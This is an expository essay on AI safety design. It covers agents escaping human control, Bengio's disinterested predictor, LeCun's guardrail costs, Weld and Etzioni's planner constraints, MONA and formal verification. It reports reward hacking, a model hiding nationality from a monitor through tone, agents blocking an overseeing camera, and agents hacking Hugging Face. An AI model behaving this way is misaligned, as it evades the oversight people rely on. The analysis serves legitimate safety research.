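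Many space probes work the first time because engineers can test the parts on the ground and understand the physics of flight well enough to calculate how the whole probe will behave. Cohen said that researchers don't really have even a roadmap to safety for planners capable of escaping human control.

The usual objection, made by LeCun, is that capability will grow gradually through many imperfect versions. On this view, the first system able to escape will closely resemble the last one too weak to do so, and most of what engineers learn from the weaker system will apply to the stronger one.

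A small gain in capability can cause a large change in behaviour, however. The agent with a horizon of 1,000 days, for example, gains by seizing its reward only if its chance of success is above 10%. As successive versions improve, that chance might rise from 8% to 9% to 11%. The first two versions would do best to cooperate, but the third would do best to seize control, although it is only slightly more capable. An engineer who had watched the earlier versions would have seen nothing wrong.

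This sudden switch depends on agents judging their chances accurately. An agent that puts its chance of success at 30% when it is really 3% will try too early and fail visibly. Among many agents with different skills, objectives and horizons, some will probably make this mistake, and people can learn from it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, so for at least some period failed attempts would be survivable.

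Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can fully rehearse the case in which an agent really could take control, but partial rehearsals may still be useful. How much developers learn from them depends on what the early failures look like and on whether they fix the cause or only train away the visible behaviour.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed to the risks.

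The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an option between acting now and waiting. In an "if-then commitment", a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability level. For example, it might commit to tightening security and monitoring how people use the model if the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out such help. They didn't wait for proof, and they could act quickly because they had already prepared the response.

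These if-then commitments protect people only if tests can detect when a model has reached the threshold. The same report finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

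Governments can also make the evidence arrive sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points AI researchers agree on, recommends more transparency from leading developers and reporting rules that generate evidence. If such reports reveal a fault a year earlier, they add a year to W.

The dilemma affects early laws much more than early research. A mistaken law binds everyone it covers and may be hard to repeal, while a mistaken research programme wastes money and some people's time. The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose therefore needs much better evidence than funding the research that might make the ban unnecessary.

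### A predictor without goals

Bengio hopes to avoid the problem by building a different kind of system, the "Scientist AI" that he and his co-workers proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Unlike an agent, which learns to act on the world to achieve goals, a Scientist AI would learn only to explain events and estimate how probable each explanation is. People could use it to speed up research, help develop more capable AI safely, or check the actions an untrusted agent proposes.

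A predictor can acquire goals that nobody gave it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in language models. Training on human writing can teach a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training on people's ratings then rewards the model for how its answers affect the raters.

The example of a bank shows why the second route matters. If a trusted predictor announces a 90% chance that the bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the predictor announces 5%, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Both forecasts look accurate. If developers score the predictor on how its published forecasts turn out, training can favour whichever announcement makes the future easier to predict, and so teach the predictor to steer events.

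Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose to cut this loop by preventing the consequences of the predictor's published answers from affecting its training or the choice of which predictor to use next. They call such a predictor "disinterested" because it isn't trained to favour any of the outcomes its answers might bring about. Training should bring its answers closer to the probabilities that follow from the data by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. They offer two semi-formal arguments, one that the predictions will be accurate and one that the outputs will be safe to use. Both depend on the predictor's honesty, meaning that its answers approximate those probabilities.

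To give honest answers, the predictor has to separate what is true from what people say. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes a "truthification pipeline" that rewrites the training data, using one wording for verified facts and another for people's claims. "The bank is sound" and "the bank's director wrote that the bank is sound" then become different statements, and a user can ask for the probability of either. Bengio expects that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

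He told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and was now "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. Fortune attributes the change to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. His confidence is a reason to pursue the idea, but a trained predictor that stayed honest at a high level of capability would be much stronger evidence.

A system without goals also doesn't do what most customers want. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio acknowledged that "what the world is demanding and building" is agents with goals. In the short term, he proposes using the predictor as a guardrail around them. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and ordinary code would block the action if the estimate were too high. The guardrail is a constraint on predicted harm in the planning problem, so it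 still fails if the predictor is wrong or if nobody queries it about the relevant harm.

The predictor could also easily become part of an agent. A program could use it to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to earn the most money, carry out that action, and repeat. The predictor would then be the world model and the program the planner, and the whole system would have a goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that some uses need agency, and they would put it in separate code that people can inspect and the predictor can override. People could then see the goal, but somebody would still have to choose a good one.

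### LeCun's reply

Bengio presented his idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and LeCun wrote that he disagreed with "the whole premise". The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply. LeCun doubts that any system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason. He thinks they are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

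LeCun recommends giving systems goals and designing them so that they "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". The goals must include guardrails that the system's design forces it to obey. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made a similar appeal to planning researchers in 1994.

The disagreement about objectives is partly about words. Bengio's predictor is trained to make its probabilities fit the evidence, which is an objective, but it is meant to have no preference about what happens in the world as a result. A weather forecast from such a program would be useful even though the program had no preference about whether it rained. LeCun's argument is stronger for systems that act, because a robot can't choose what to do next without some way of ranking its options.

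The two proposals are more alike than they appear in the exchange. Both separate prediction from the choice of action, and both would reject actions with harmful predicted results. Bengio mainly worries that the predictor may contain a hidden goal. LeCun relies on a goal that engineers write down, so they must write it correctly.

Part of the argument from withheld reward doesn't apply to LeCun's design. If a planner computes its cost from predicted states of the world, there may be no reward signal for it to take control of. Instrumental convergence still applies, because the planner may predict a lower cost if it stays switched on. Its guardrails would therefore have to explicitly cover shutdown and anything else its designers want it to leave alone.

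## The case for building limits into the planner

LeCun's wish for systems that can only pursue the goals people give them has a precedent from the 1990s, when planners were small programs that worked with lists of facts. In *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed putting safety limits inside the planner's search so that it never returns a plan that breaks them. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a person, which takes priority over obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe that a computer could run in a reasonable time.

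In Weld and Etzioni's main example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. They considered giving the agent a score for every possible state of the world, but it would have to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and might have to examine every plan to find it. They also considered making the agent prove each action harmless before taking it, but this would take far too long. So they narrowed the definition of harm until a planner could check for it quickly.

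### Dont-disturb and restore

Their stronger limit is called *dont-disturb*. If C is a condition, dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false at any point in its plan. With $W_0$ as the world at the start and $W_j$ as the world after the j-th of n actions, the rule is:

$$\text{if } C \text{ holds in } W_0,\ \text{then } C \text{ holds in } W_j \text{ for every } j=1,\dots,n$$

For the disk, C might be "this file is on the backup tape or still on the disk", and the rule applies to each file separately.

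The agent doesn't have to repair violations present at the start. If everyone can already read a private file, the agent may leave it that way, but it can't expose another. Weld and Etzioni assumed a world in which nothing changes unless the agent acts, so doing nothing satisfies every dont-disturb rule at once. The rules therefore can't contradict each other.

A *restore* rule is weaker. The agent may make C false along the way, but if C was true at the start, it must be true at the end. For example, an agent searching old mail can unpack compressed files as long as it recompresses them afterwards.

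The dont-disturb rule takes priority over the user's orders, so the agent refuses an order that it can carry out only by destroying files. The restore rule ranks below the user's orders, so the agent obeys even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

### Four repairs

Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. Deleting a document called paper.tex breaks the backup rule if the document isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

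- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and the planner can add it. This doesn't apply here, because paper.tex exists.
- *Confront*: if the effect happens only under some condition, the planner can add the action and make sure the condition is false. Saving a new file destroys an old one only if they share a name, for instance, so the planner could pick another name. But deletion has no such condition.
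- *Evade*: the planner can keep the rule true in spite of the effect. Here it copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
- *Refuse*: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The agent must therefore archive the document or leave it alone. The check takes little computation, since its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule. The search may take longer, however. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to examine, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop if none exists.

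Restore rules offer a weaker guarantee. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds steps to clean up and abandons any clean-up it can't achieve. It doesn't reconsider the original plan, so it can choose a method that leaves a permanent mess even when a tidier one was available.

If the planner follows this procedure, no plan it returns will break a dont-disturb rule. But this guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The agent must start with complete and correct knowledge of the world, nothing but the agent may change that world, and every action must have entirely predictable effects, all of which the programmers must list. If they forget that deleting a file breaks the shortcuts that lead to it, a rule protecting shortcuts won't stop the planner from deleting the file.

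Weld and Etzioni said the most important open problem was weakening the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They also left open how to limit waste when a task has to use something up. They had no good way to make an agent prevent harm that people do to themselves. Such an agent might tidy up while its user was still working, or spend all its time looking for dangers.

### LeCun's architecture

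Learned world models offer a way round part of this problem, because nobody has to list every effect by hand. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that learns to predict the effects of its actions, largely by observation, and plans with those predictions. He divides it into modules:

- *Perception* estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
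- The *world model* predicts the states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions.
- The *actor* proposes sequences and searches for better ones.
- The *cost* assigns a number to each predicted state, with a higher number for a worse state.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

A short-term memory also keeps track of states and their costs.

Suppose this system controls the robot that must cross a room with a vase in it. The perception module locates the vase, and the actor proposes the straight route. The world model predicts that this route would break the vase, which gives it a high cost, so the actor tries other routes until it finds one with a lower cost. This is model predictive control, except that the system learns its world model and part of its cost function.

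The cost has a fixed part and a learned part. Engineers write the *intrinsic cost*, which covers basic drives and stays the same however much the system learns. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the planner doesn't have to simulate everything to the end. The total cost of a state s is

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

where the $IC_i$ are the fixed terms, the $TC_j$ are the learned ones, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights.

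In the 2022 paper, LeCun mentions safety guardrails in a single sentence, as terms in the intrinsic cost. His 2024 lecture slides cover them in more detail. He applies the task cost to the final predicted state and the guardrail costs to every state along the way, so reaching the right place doesn't cancel a robot's penalty for breaking a vase. For long tasks, he stacks several planners and applies guardrails at each level. On a trip from New York to Paris, for example, one planner sets the goal of getting to the airport, and a lower one works out how to reach the street and find a taxi.

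LeCun concludes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction", meaning that they choose actions only through a search that already includes the guardrail costs. A language model has no such step, and fine-tuning only makes bad answers less likely. LeCun illustrates the difference with a formula in which each word has a probability e of making the answer wrong, so an answer of n words is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At e = 1%, a 100-word answer is correct only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but language-model agents often correct their mistakes.

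### How much the construction guarantees

The configurator sets the weights, so it can weaken a guardrail without altering it. In the vase example, the straight route cost 6 and the way round cost 10, so a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase was enough to send the robot round it. If the configurator gives that penalty a weight of u, the straight route costs 6 + 5u, and the robot breaks the vase whenever u is below 0.8. LeCun recommended keeping adjustments to the intrinsic cost simple, since complex ones could make the guardrails hard to control. He left open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

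The architecture also has a faster mode that bypasses the guardrails. Planning is slow, so LeCun adds a trained policy that goes straight from the perceived state to an action, without using the world model or the cost. The policy learns by imitating the planner's choices. It will usually copy safe behaviour from safe plans, but in an unfamiliar situation nothing checks what it does. As described, the "by construction" claim applies only to the slower mode. Engineers could close the gap by running each fast action through the world model and cost first, though they would lose some of the speed.

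The design makes plans easier to inspect. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, argues that people could read the predicted states and block any plan that contains a catastrophe. To do this, they would need to understand how the world model represents a catastrophe. The modules must also keep to their roles. The post warns that if engineers train them all together, the world model or the configurator might itself start to steer the system's behaviour, and the displayed plan would then no longer fully explain what the system does.

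LeCun is now trying to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). He left Meta and raised about a billion dollars for it, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" as the last of four properties it wants its systems to have, after understanding the real world, persistent memory, and reasoning and planning. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The 2022 paper and the 2024 slides still appear to be the fullest public account of how its guardrails might work.

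### Who writes the costs

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, makes the most detailed criticism in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts much of the architecture but objects that LeCun never specifies the intrinsic cost on which its safety depends. LeCun gives examples, such as hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure at seeing people happy, but no code and no detailed argument that a system with these drives would be safe.

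Several of these drives could make matters worse. A robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it recharging. A curious robot has a reason to escape from people who might give it nothing new to explore. Byrnes argues that removing those drives wouldn't be enough, because instrumental convergence applies to useful goals too, such as designing a better solar cell. The system therefore needs some cost that makes it care about people or accept their control.

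Byrnes tries to fill in the missing details. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. Suppose the robot then straps people to beds and keeps them on a constant heroin drip, and they thank it for doing so. The cameras would show people nearby who are joyful, grateful and in no pain, so the network may give this scene a nearly perfect score. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't do something of the kind, though he doesn't say that it necessarily would.

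Even if the raters scored every scene they saw correctly, the learned cost might be inaccurate in new situations. The frozen network has to evaluate scenes unlike its training examples, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the system has tried. Searching for low-cost plans makes both problems worse. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of one plan in 100,000, a planner that picks at random will almost never choose such a plan, but one that compares a million plans will find about ten and favor them because their estimated costs are low.

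One possible remedy is a penalty that keeps the planner close to familiar situations. Byrnes thinks some version of this may be promising, but the obvious ones would stop the system from learning new things or doing research.

Harm also has to be expressible in the world model's terms. LeCun's cost module reads the model's internal representation of a state, which is a long list of learned numbers. Suppose one of those numbers rises when a person is in pain, and engineers write a guardrail that penalises it. As the world model keeps learning, that number may come to represent something else, and the fixed guardrail would then penalise the wrong thing. Byrnes raised this difficulty in the discussion below his post. Another participant suggested changing the world model only between versions, perhaps so slowly that it hardly changes over five years. Engineers could then check the guardrails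 against each new version, but the system could do little learning during use.

Hand-written rules don't have this problem, because in Weld and Etzioni's planner a programmer decides what "on tape" means and that meaning doesn't change. LeCun's model can predict effects nobody listed, but engineers then have to find the harm among concepts they didn't choose.

Byrnes thinks the problem can probably be solved, since human brains somehow produce kindness, but he calls this argument decent, not strong. He wants researchers to solve it before they build the rest. Otherwise, they may publish a working method for building capable, self-interested systems years before anyone knows how to build friendly ones.

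### Guardrails as laws

In the 2024 slides, LeCun answers the question of who could write good objectives by noting that people have long designed them for "human and superhuman entities" through "law making". The superhuman entities are presumably organisations such as companies.

Comparing guardrails to laws supports his argument in two ways. Laws are always incomplete, and societies cope by amending them. A guardrail can also be stricter than a law, because a driver can decide to speed, but a planner can't choose an action without counting the guardrail's cost.

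Laws, however, rely on people's consciences. Most people wouldn't poison a neighbour even if the criminal code didn't mention poison, so the code only has to deal with the cases where conscience fails. A planner has only its cost terms, which have to serve as both conscience and law. Judges can also consider what a law was meant to achieve when a case doesn't fit its wording, whereas a cost function returns a number for any state, including states its designers never imagined.

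Companies are a closer match for planners, since they employ experts to look for gaps in the rules. In tax law, advisers find a loophole, the legislature closes it, and the advisers look for the next one. This cycle is tolerable because the state can afford the lost revenue and still has the power to close the loophole. It is a good precedent for repairing guardrails as problems appear, but only in systems that people can still overrule.

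Amending the guardrails is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2022 paper, which requires that neither learning nor outside intervention can change the intrinsic cost. In 2019 he had argued that people must be able to change a system's objective. Both requirements could be met if the guardrails stay fixed within one version and engineers replace them in the next. But instrumental convergence would give the planner a reason to avoid the replacement, unless its current guardrails forbid it to do so.

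LeCun wants the systems to be open source, with shared guardrails. A separate guardrail term is easy to add, but anyone with a copy of the system can also easily delete it. LeCun replies that "the Good Guys' AI police" would take down harmful systems.

LeCun proposes that engineers find the right guardrails by trial and error in sandboxes, which are sealed environments for testing. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". If he's right, better engineering would have stopped the agents, but leading companies can't yet be trusted to carry out his trial and error safely. He added that the agents did exactly what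 people had asked, which is also how a planner behaves when a guardrail is missing.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Weld and Etzioni's rules and LeCun's cost terms both need a place in the planner where an engineer can put them, which agents trained by reinforcement learning often lack. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), instead proposes limiting how far ahead the training process optimises. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

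The method targets a form of *specification gaming*, which means meeting an objective as written in a way its designers did not want. (Farquhar and colleagues use the common alternative name, reward hacking.) In the multi-step form, an early action earns little by itself but sets up a later cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such actions because it credits each one with the rewards that follow. At step t, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

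$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T$$

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. Under MONA it learns to maximise only

$$r_t+A_t$$

where $A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges the action without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Unlike a monitor, the method doesn't require anyone to detect the cheat.

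Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of them with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both received the same feedback, so the difference came from how far ahead each was trained to optimize.

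In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

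In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it's weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to develop one.

The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent was meant to push in only one box. If it blocked the camera first, it could push in both, which increased its total reward as long as this took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with long training horizons learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent didn't.

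Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary the horizon and the quality of the overseer's advice. Longer horizons improved performance but made tampering more likely, and an agent with poor advice needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with very noisy advice, some horizons gave good performance without tampering.

### What short-sighted training costs

MONA works only if the overseer's approval of a step doesn't depend on the step's result. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy. Overseers therefore have to judge a step without using its result, the most obvious evidence of whether it was good.

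MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Designers have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and for very capable systems that may mean very small steps. An agent can also gain by making its current step look better than it is. And MONA only removes the incentive that training provides, so a model whose tendency to cheat has another source may still cheat.

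The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder until they saw how well it worked. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The loss matters little where an ordinary good answer is enough, but it matters to a company that wants discoveries, because MONA would discourage the unexpected strategies the company is looking for.

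Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend using the method on the systems of January 2025. They considered those systems too weak, and too rarely used in high-stakes settings, to justify the loss. They published the method because they thought researchers should study such trade-offs before anyone needed the answer. The hacking of Hugging Face the following year suggests that the weakness of AI systems was already becoming less of a reason to forgo the method.

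### When the prediction is right, and when it isn't

If the world model is right and the rules describe the harm, a planner with Weld and Etzioni's rules will never cause it. LeCun's penalties can give nearly as strong a guarantee if engineers know the most the planner could gain by causing the harm. Suppose no route across any room takes more than 50 steps. A penalty of 51 for a broken vase then outweighs every possible saving, and the robot breaks the vase only when no other route exists. This guarantee holds as long as the configurator can't lower the penalty's weight or raise the task's. For open-ended goals such as making money, nobody knows the largest possible gain, so nobody can be certain that a penalty is large enough.

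MONA can work even if the agent's own predictions are wrong, as long as the overseer's are good. It suits cases where people can recognise a bad step but couldn't write a rule that covers all bad steps.

World models are uncertain in practice, and LeCun lists planning with inaccurate ones as an unsolved problem. He describes two ways to handle uncertainty, planning for the average case or for the worst. Suppose each step adds 1 to a route's total and breaking the vase adds 100. The straight route takes 6 steps and has a 1% chance of breaking the vase, while the way round takes 10 steps and is safe. The straight route's average total is 6 + 1 = 7, so a planner that uses averages takes the risk. Its worst-case total is 106, so a cautious planner goes round. In an unfamiliar house, though, every route may have some conceivable bad outcome, which leaves the cautious planner with no safe choice.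 And if the model rules out a vase that is really there, the penalty for breaking it isn't included in either total.

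## The case for proving a planner safe before use

A planner that prepares for the worst case has to work out the dangers again for every plan. Some researchers want the stronger assurance of a mathematical proof, completed before anyone uses the system, that nothing it could choose to do will break a given rule.

Engineers call this *formal verification*. They write down a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and the property they want, then show that the property holds in every case the two models allow. For the robot with the vase, the model of the system might be its procedure for accepting routes. The model of the surroundings might include the assumptions that vases stand still and that the camera detects them all. The property would be that the robot never touches a vase. The proof covers every room that fits the model, including rooms that nobody has tested. It gives no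 assurance where the model is wrong, as when the camera missed the glass vase.

The two main methods are model checking and theorem proving. A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach and, if it finds a violation, lists the steps that led there. A theorem prover reasons with symbols, so it can handle quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance, but it usually needs more human help.

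### A safety filter for a car

It is hard to prove anything about a planner that is very large or learned its behaviour from data. A *safety filter* avoids the problem by checking each action the planner proposes and replacing any that could lead to an unsafe state. Engineers then only have to prove that the filter works.

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its brakes slow it at a rate b. It stops after v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b). If d is the gap to the obstacle, the car is safe while

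$$d\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop, so a 15 m gap is enough. If the planner proposes holding that speed for half a second, the gap would shrink to 10 m, which still leaves just enough room, and the filter allows it. If the planner then proposes another half-second at the same speed, the gap would shrink to 5 m, so the filter brakes instead.

The last step of the proof is to show that a car that starts braking in a safe state stays in one until it stops. This is true because the gap and the stopping distance shrink equally fast while the car brakes at rate b. The result holds whatever the planner proposes, even if nobody understands how the planner works.

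On a wet road, the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 m to stop. The filter still assumes 5 m/s², so it accepts the 15 m gap. Even if the car brakes immediately, it will hit the obstacle at 5 m/s. The proof is valid, but it relies on a wrong model of the road.

An engineer could set the filter for a wet road at all times. The car would then keep twice the necessary distance in dry weather, and it still wouldn't be safe on ice, where braking at 1 m/s² would take 50 m.

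### The Remote Agent

In May 1999, a planning system called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched to test new technology. Controllers gave it goals instead of detailed commands. Its planner produced a schedule of activities, a program called the Executive carried it out by running many tasks at once, and a third program diagnosed faults.

Two years before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the Executive with the model checker SPIN, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, keeping mainly the part that stops tasks from making conflicting demands, such as switching a camera on and off at the same time. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and a typical SPIN search then took no more than about 20 seconds. They found five errors,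 four of which could break a property the team had specified.

One error was in a task that watches for faults and sleeps when there is nothing to do. Before sleeping, the task checks whether anything has changed. If a change occurs after this check but before the task falls asleep, the task misses the signal and sleeps through the fault. The team suggested preventing any other task from running between the check and the sleep.

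NASA also tested the Remote Agent extensively by conventional means. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report finding and fixing more than 800 bugs in six months. They ran most tests on simple simulators, because one of the most realistic test beds could run only ten tests in four weeks. They also built a "safety net", a single command that either ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could send to switch off the Remote Agent completely.

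The Remote Agent took over on the morning of 17 May. By seven the next morning, it had failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. Two tasks in the Executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was an error of the same form as the one from 1997, but in a part of the Executive that programmers had written after the check ended. Only a rare coincidence of timing could trigger the error, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced it.

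The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. Controllers stopped the experiment after it had met about 70% of its objectives, and the team found the cause that afternoon. The team wrote a fix, but the mission's managers thought it needed more testing and didn't send it. On Friday the unfixed software flew the spacecraft for six more hours and met the remaining objectives.

Meanwhile, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the fault, knowing only roughly where it lay. They received the code on Friday. Several of them noticed that it resembled the error from 1997, which narrowed the search, and on Sunday morning their model checker reported the deadlock.

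The case is good evidence for formal verification, because an exhaustive search can find rare timing coincidences that tests miss. But the 1997 team was evaluating a method and didn't have the resources to check the whole Executive. To prevent the deadlock, someone would have had to keep checking the code as programmers added to it.

People who prefer to learn from use can also cite the case. Nicola Muscettola of NASA told the journalist John McHale that the software had run about 3,000 times on Earth without showing the bug, and that the bug's appearance was an example of why NASA had tested the software in flight. NASA could tolerate this surprise because the failure was harmless and people could switch the system off. Unlike the agents that worry Cohen and Russell, the Remote Agent had no means or incentive to interfere with the switch.

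The 1997 warning is especially relevant to when safety work should start because it applied to code that nobody had yet written. It correctly described the kind of error and suggested a remedy, but it didn't prevent the deadlock because nobody used it when writing the new code.

### Checking the plans themselves

Even a flawless Executive would carry out a harmful plan. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues addressed this by checking the rules a planner uses to build plans. Engineers usually tested such rules by reading roughly a hundred sample plans. The team instead translated the rules into a model that SPIN could search for plans with an unwanted feature.

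In a small example, checking with SPIN revealed two problems in the rules for a rover that has to drill a hole and send the results to a spacecraft. SPIN first found a plan that sent the results before any drilling, because no rule required there to be data to send. With that rule added, SPIN found no plan at all, because the energy limits were too strict. The battery started with 75 units and recharging restored 25, but drilling used 70 and sending used 30. That left nothing, and the rules required a reserve of 10.

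They then applied the method to Earth Observer 1, a satellite that plans its own photographs, to check whether any plan would let its instruments read from and write to the data recorder at the same time. SPIN explored 2.5 billion states, far more than anyone could check by hand, without finding such a plan. The result wasn't a proof, because the search skipped some states to save memory and the translation left out the duration of activities.

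### How researchers checked ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed the advice by planning under uncertainty. They built a model that gives the probability of each way the two aircraft might move, then had a computer find the advice with the best expected score in every situation. A near collision has a large negative score, and alerting the pilot has a small one. Because safety is treated as a penalty, the computer can accept a slightly higher risk of a near collision in exchange for fewer alerts.

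The resulting table is too large to verify directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead began by working out a *safe region* for each piece of advice. This is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice would always prevent a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

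A simplified case shows what determines a safe region. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, and one pilot hears an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the model, the pilot may take five seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration. If the aircraft stays level until the pilot reacts, it needs about 10.5 seconds to gain 100 feet. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the instruction comes in time only if the aircraft are still at least about 11,000 feet apart.

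The researchers used a theorem prover to show that the safe regions deserve the name. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in this form:

$$(\textit{init}\wedge L)\rightarrow[((\textit{advisory};\,?L\ \cup\ \textit{skip});\ \textit{acc};\ \textit{motion})^*]\ \textit{nocol}$$

Here L means the aircraft are in the safe region for the current advice, and *init* covers simple starting conditions. The part in square brackets describes what may happen next. The system either keeps the old advice or issues new advice that passes the test L, the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star means this can repeat any number of times, and *nocol* means there is no collision. The theorem therefore covers every sequence of safe advice and every way of following it that the model allows. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*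 (2022), the proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, the table gave unsafe advice at about 15 billion points (2.3%) where safe advice existed. The other 97.7% included points where no available advice passed the test, so not all of them were safe.

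In one of the unsafe cases, an aircraft was climbing while another descended towards it from 1,200 feet above. They would have passed safely, but the table's instruction for the first aircraft to stop climbing put them on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the fault largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

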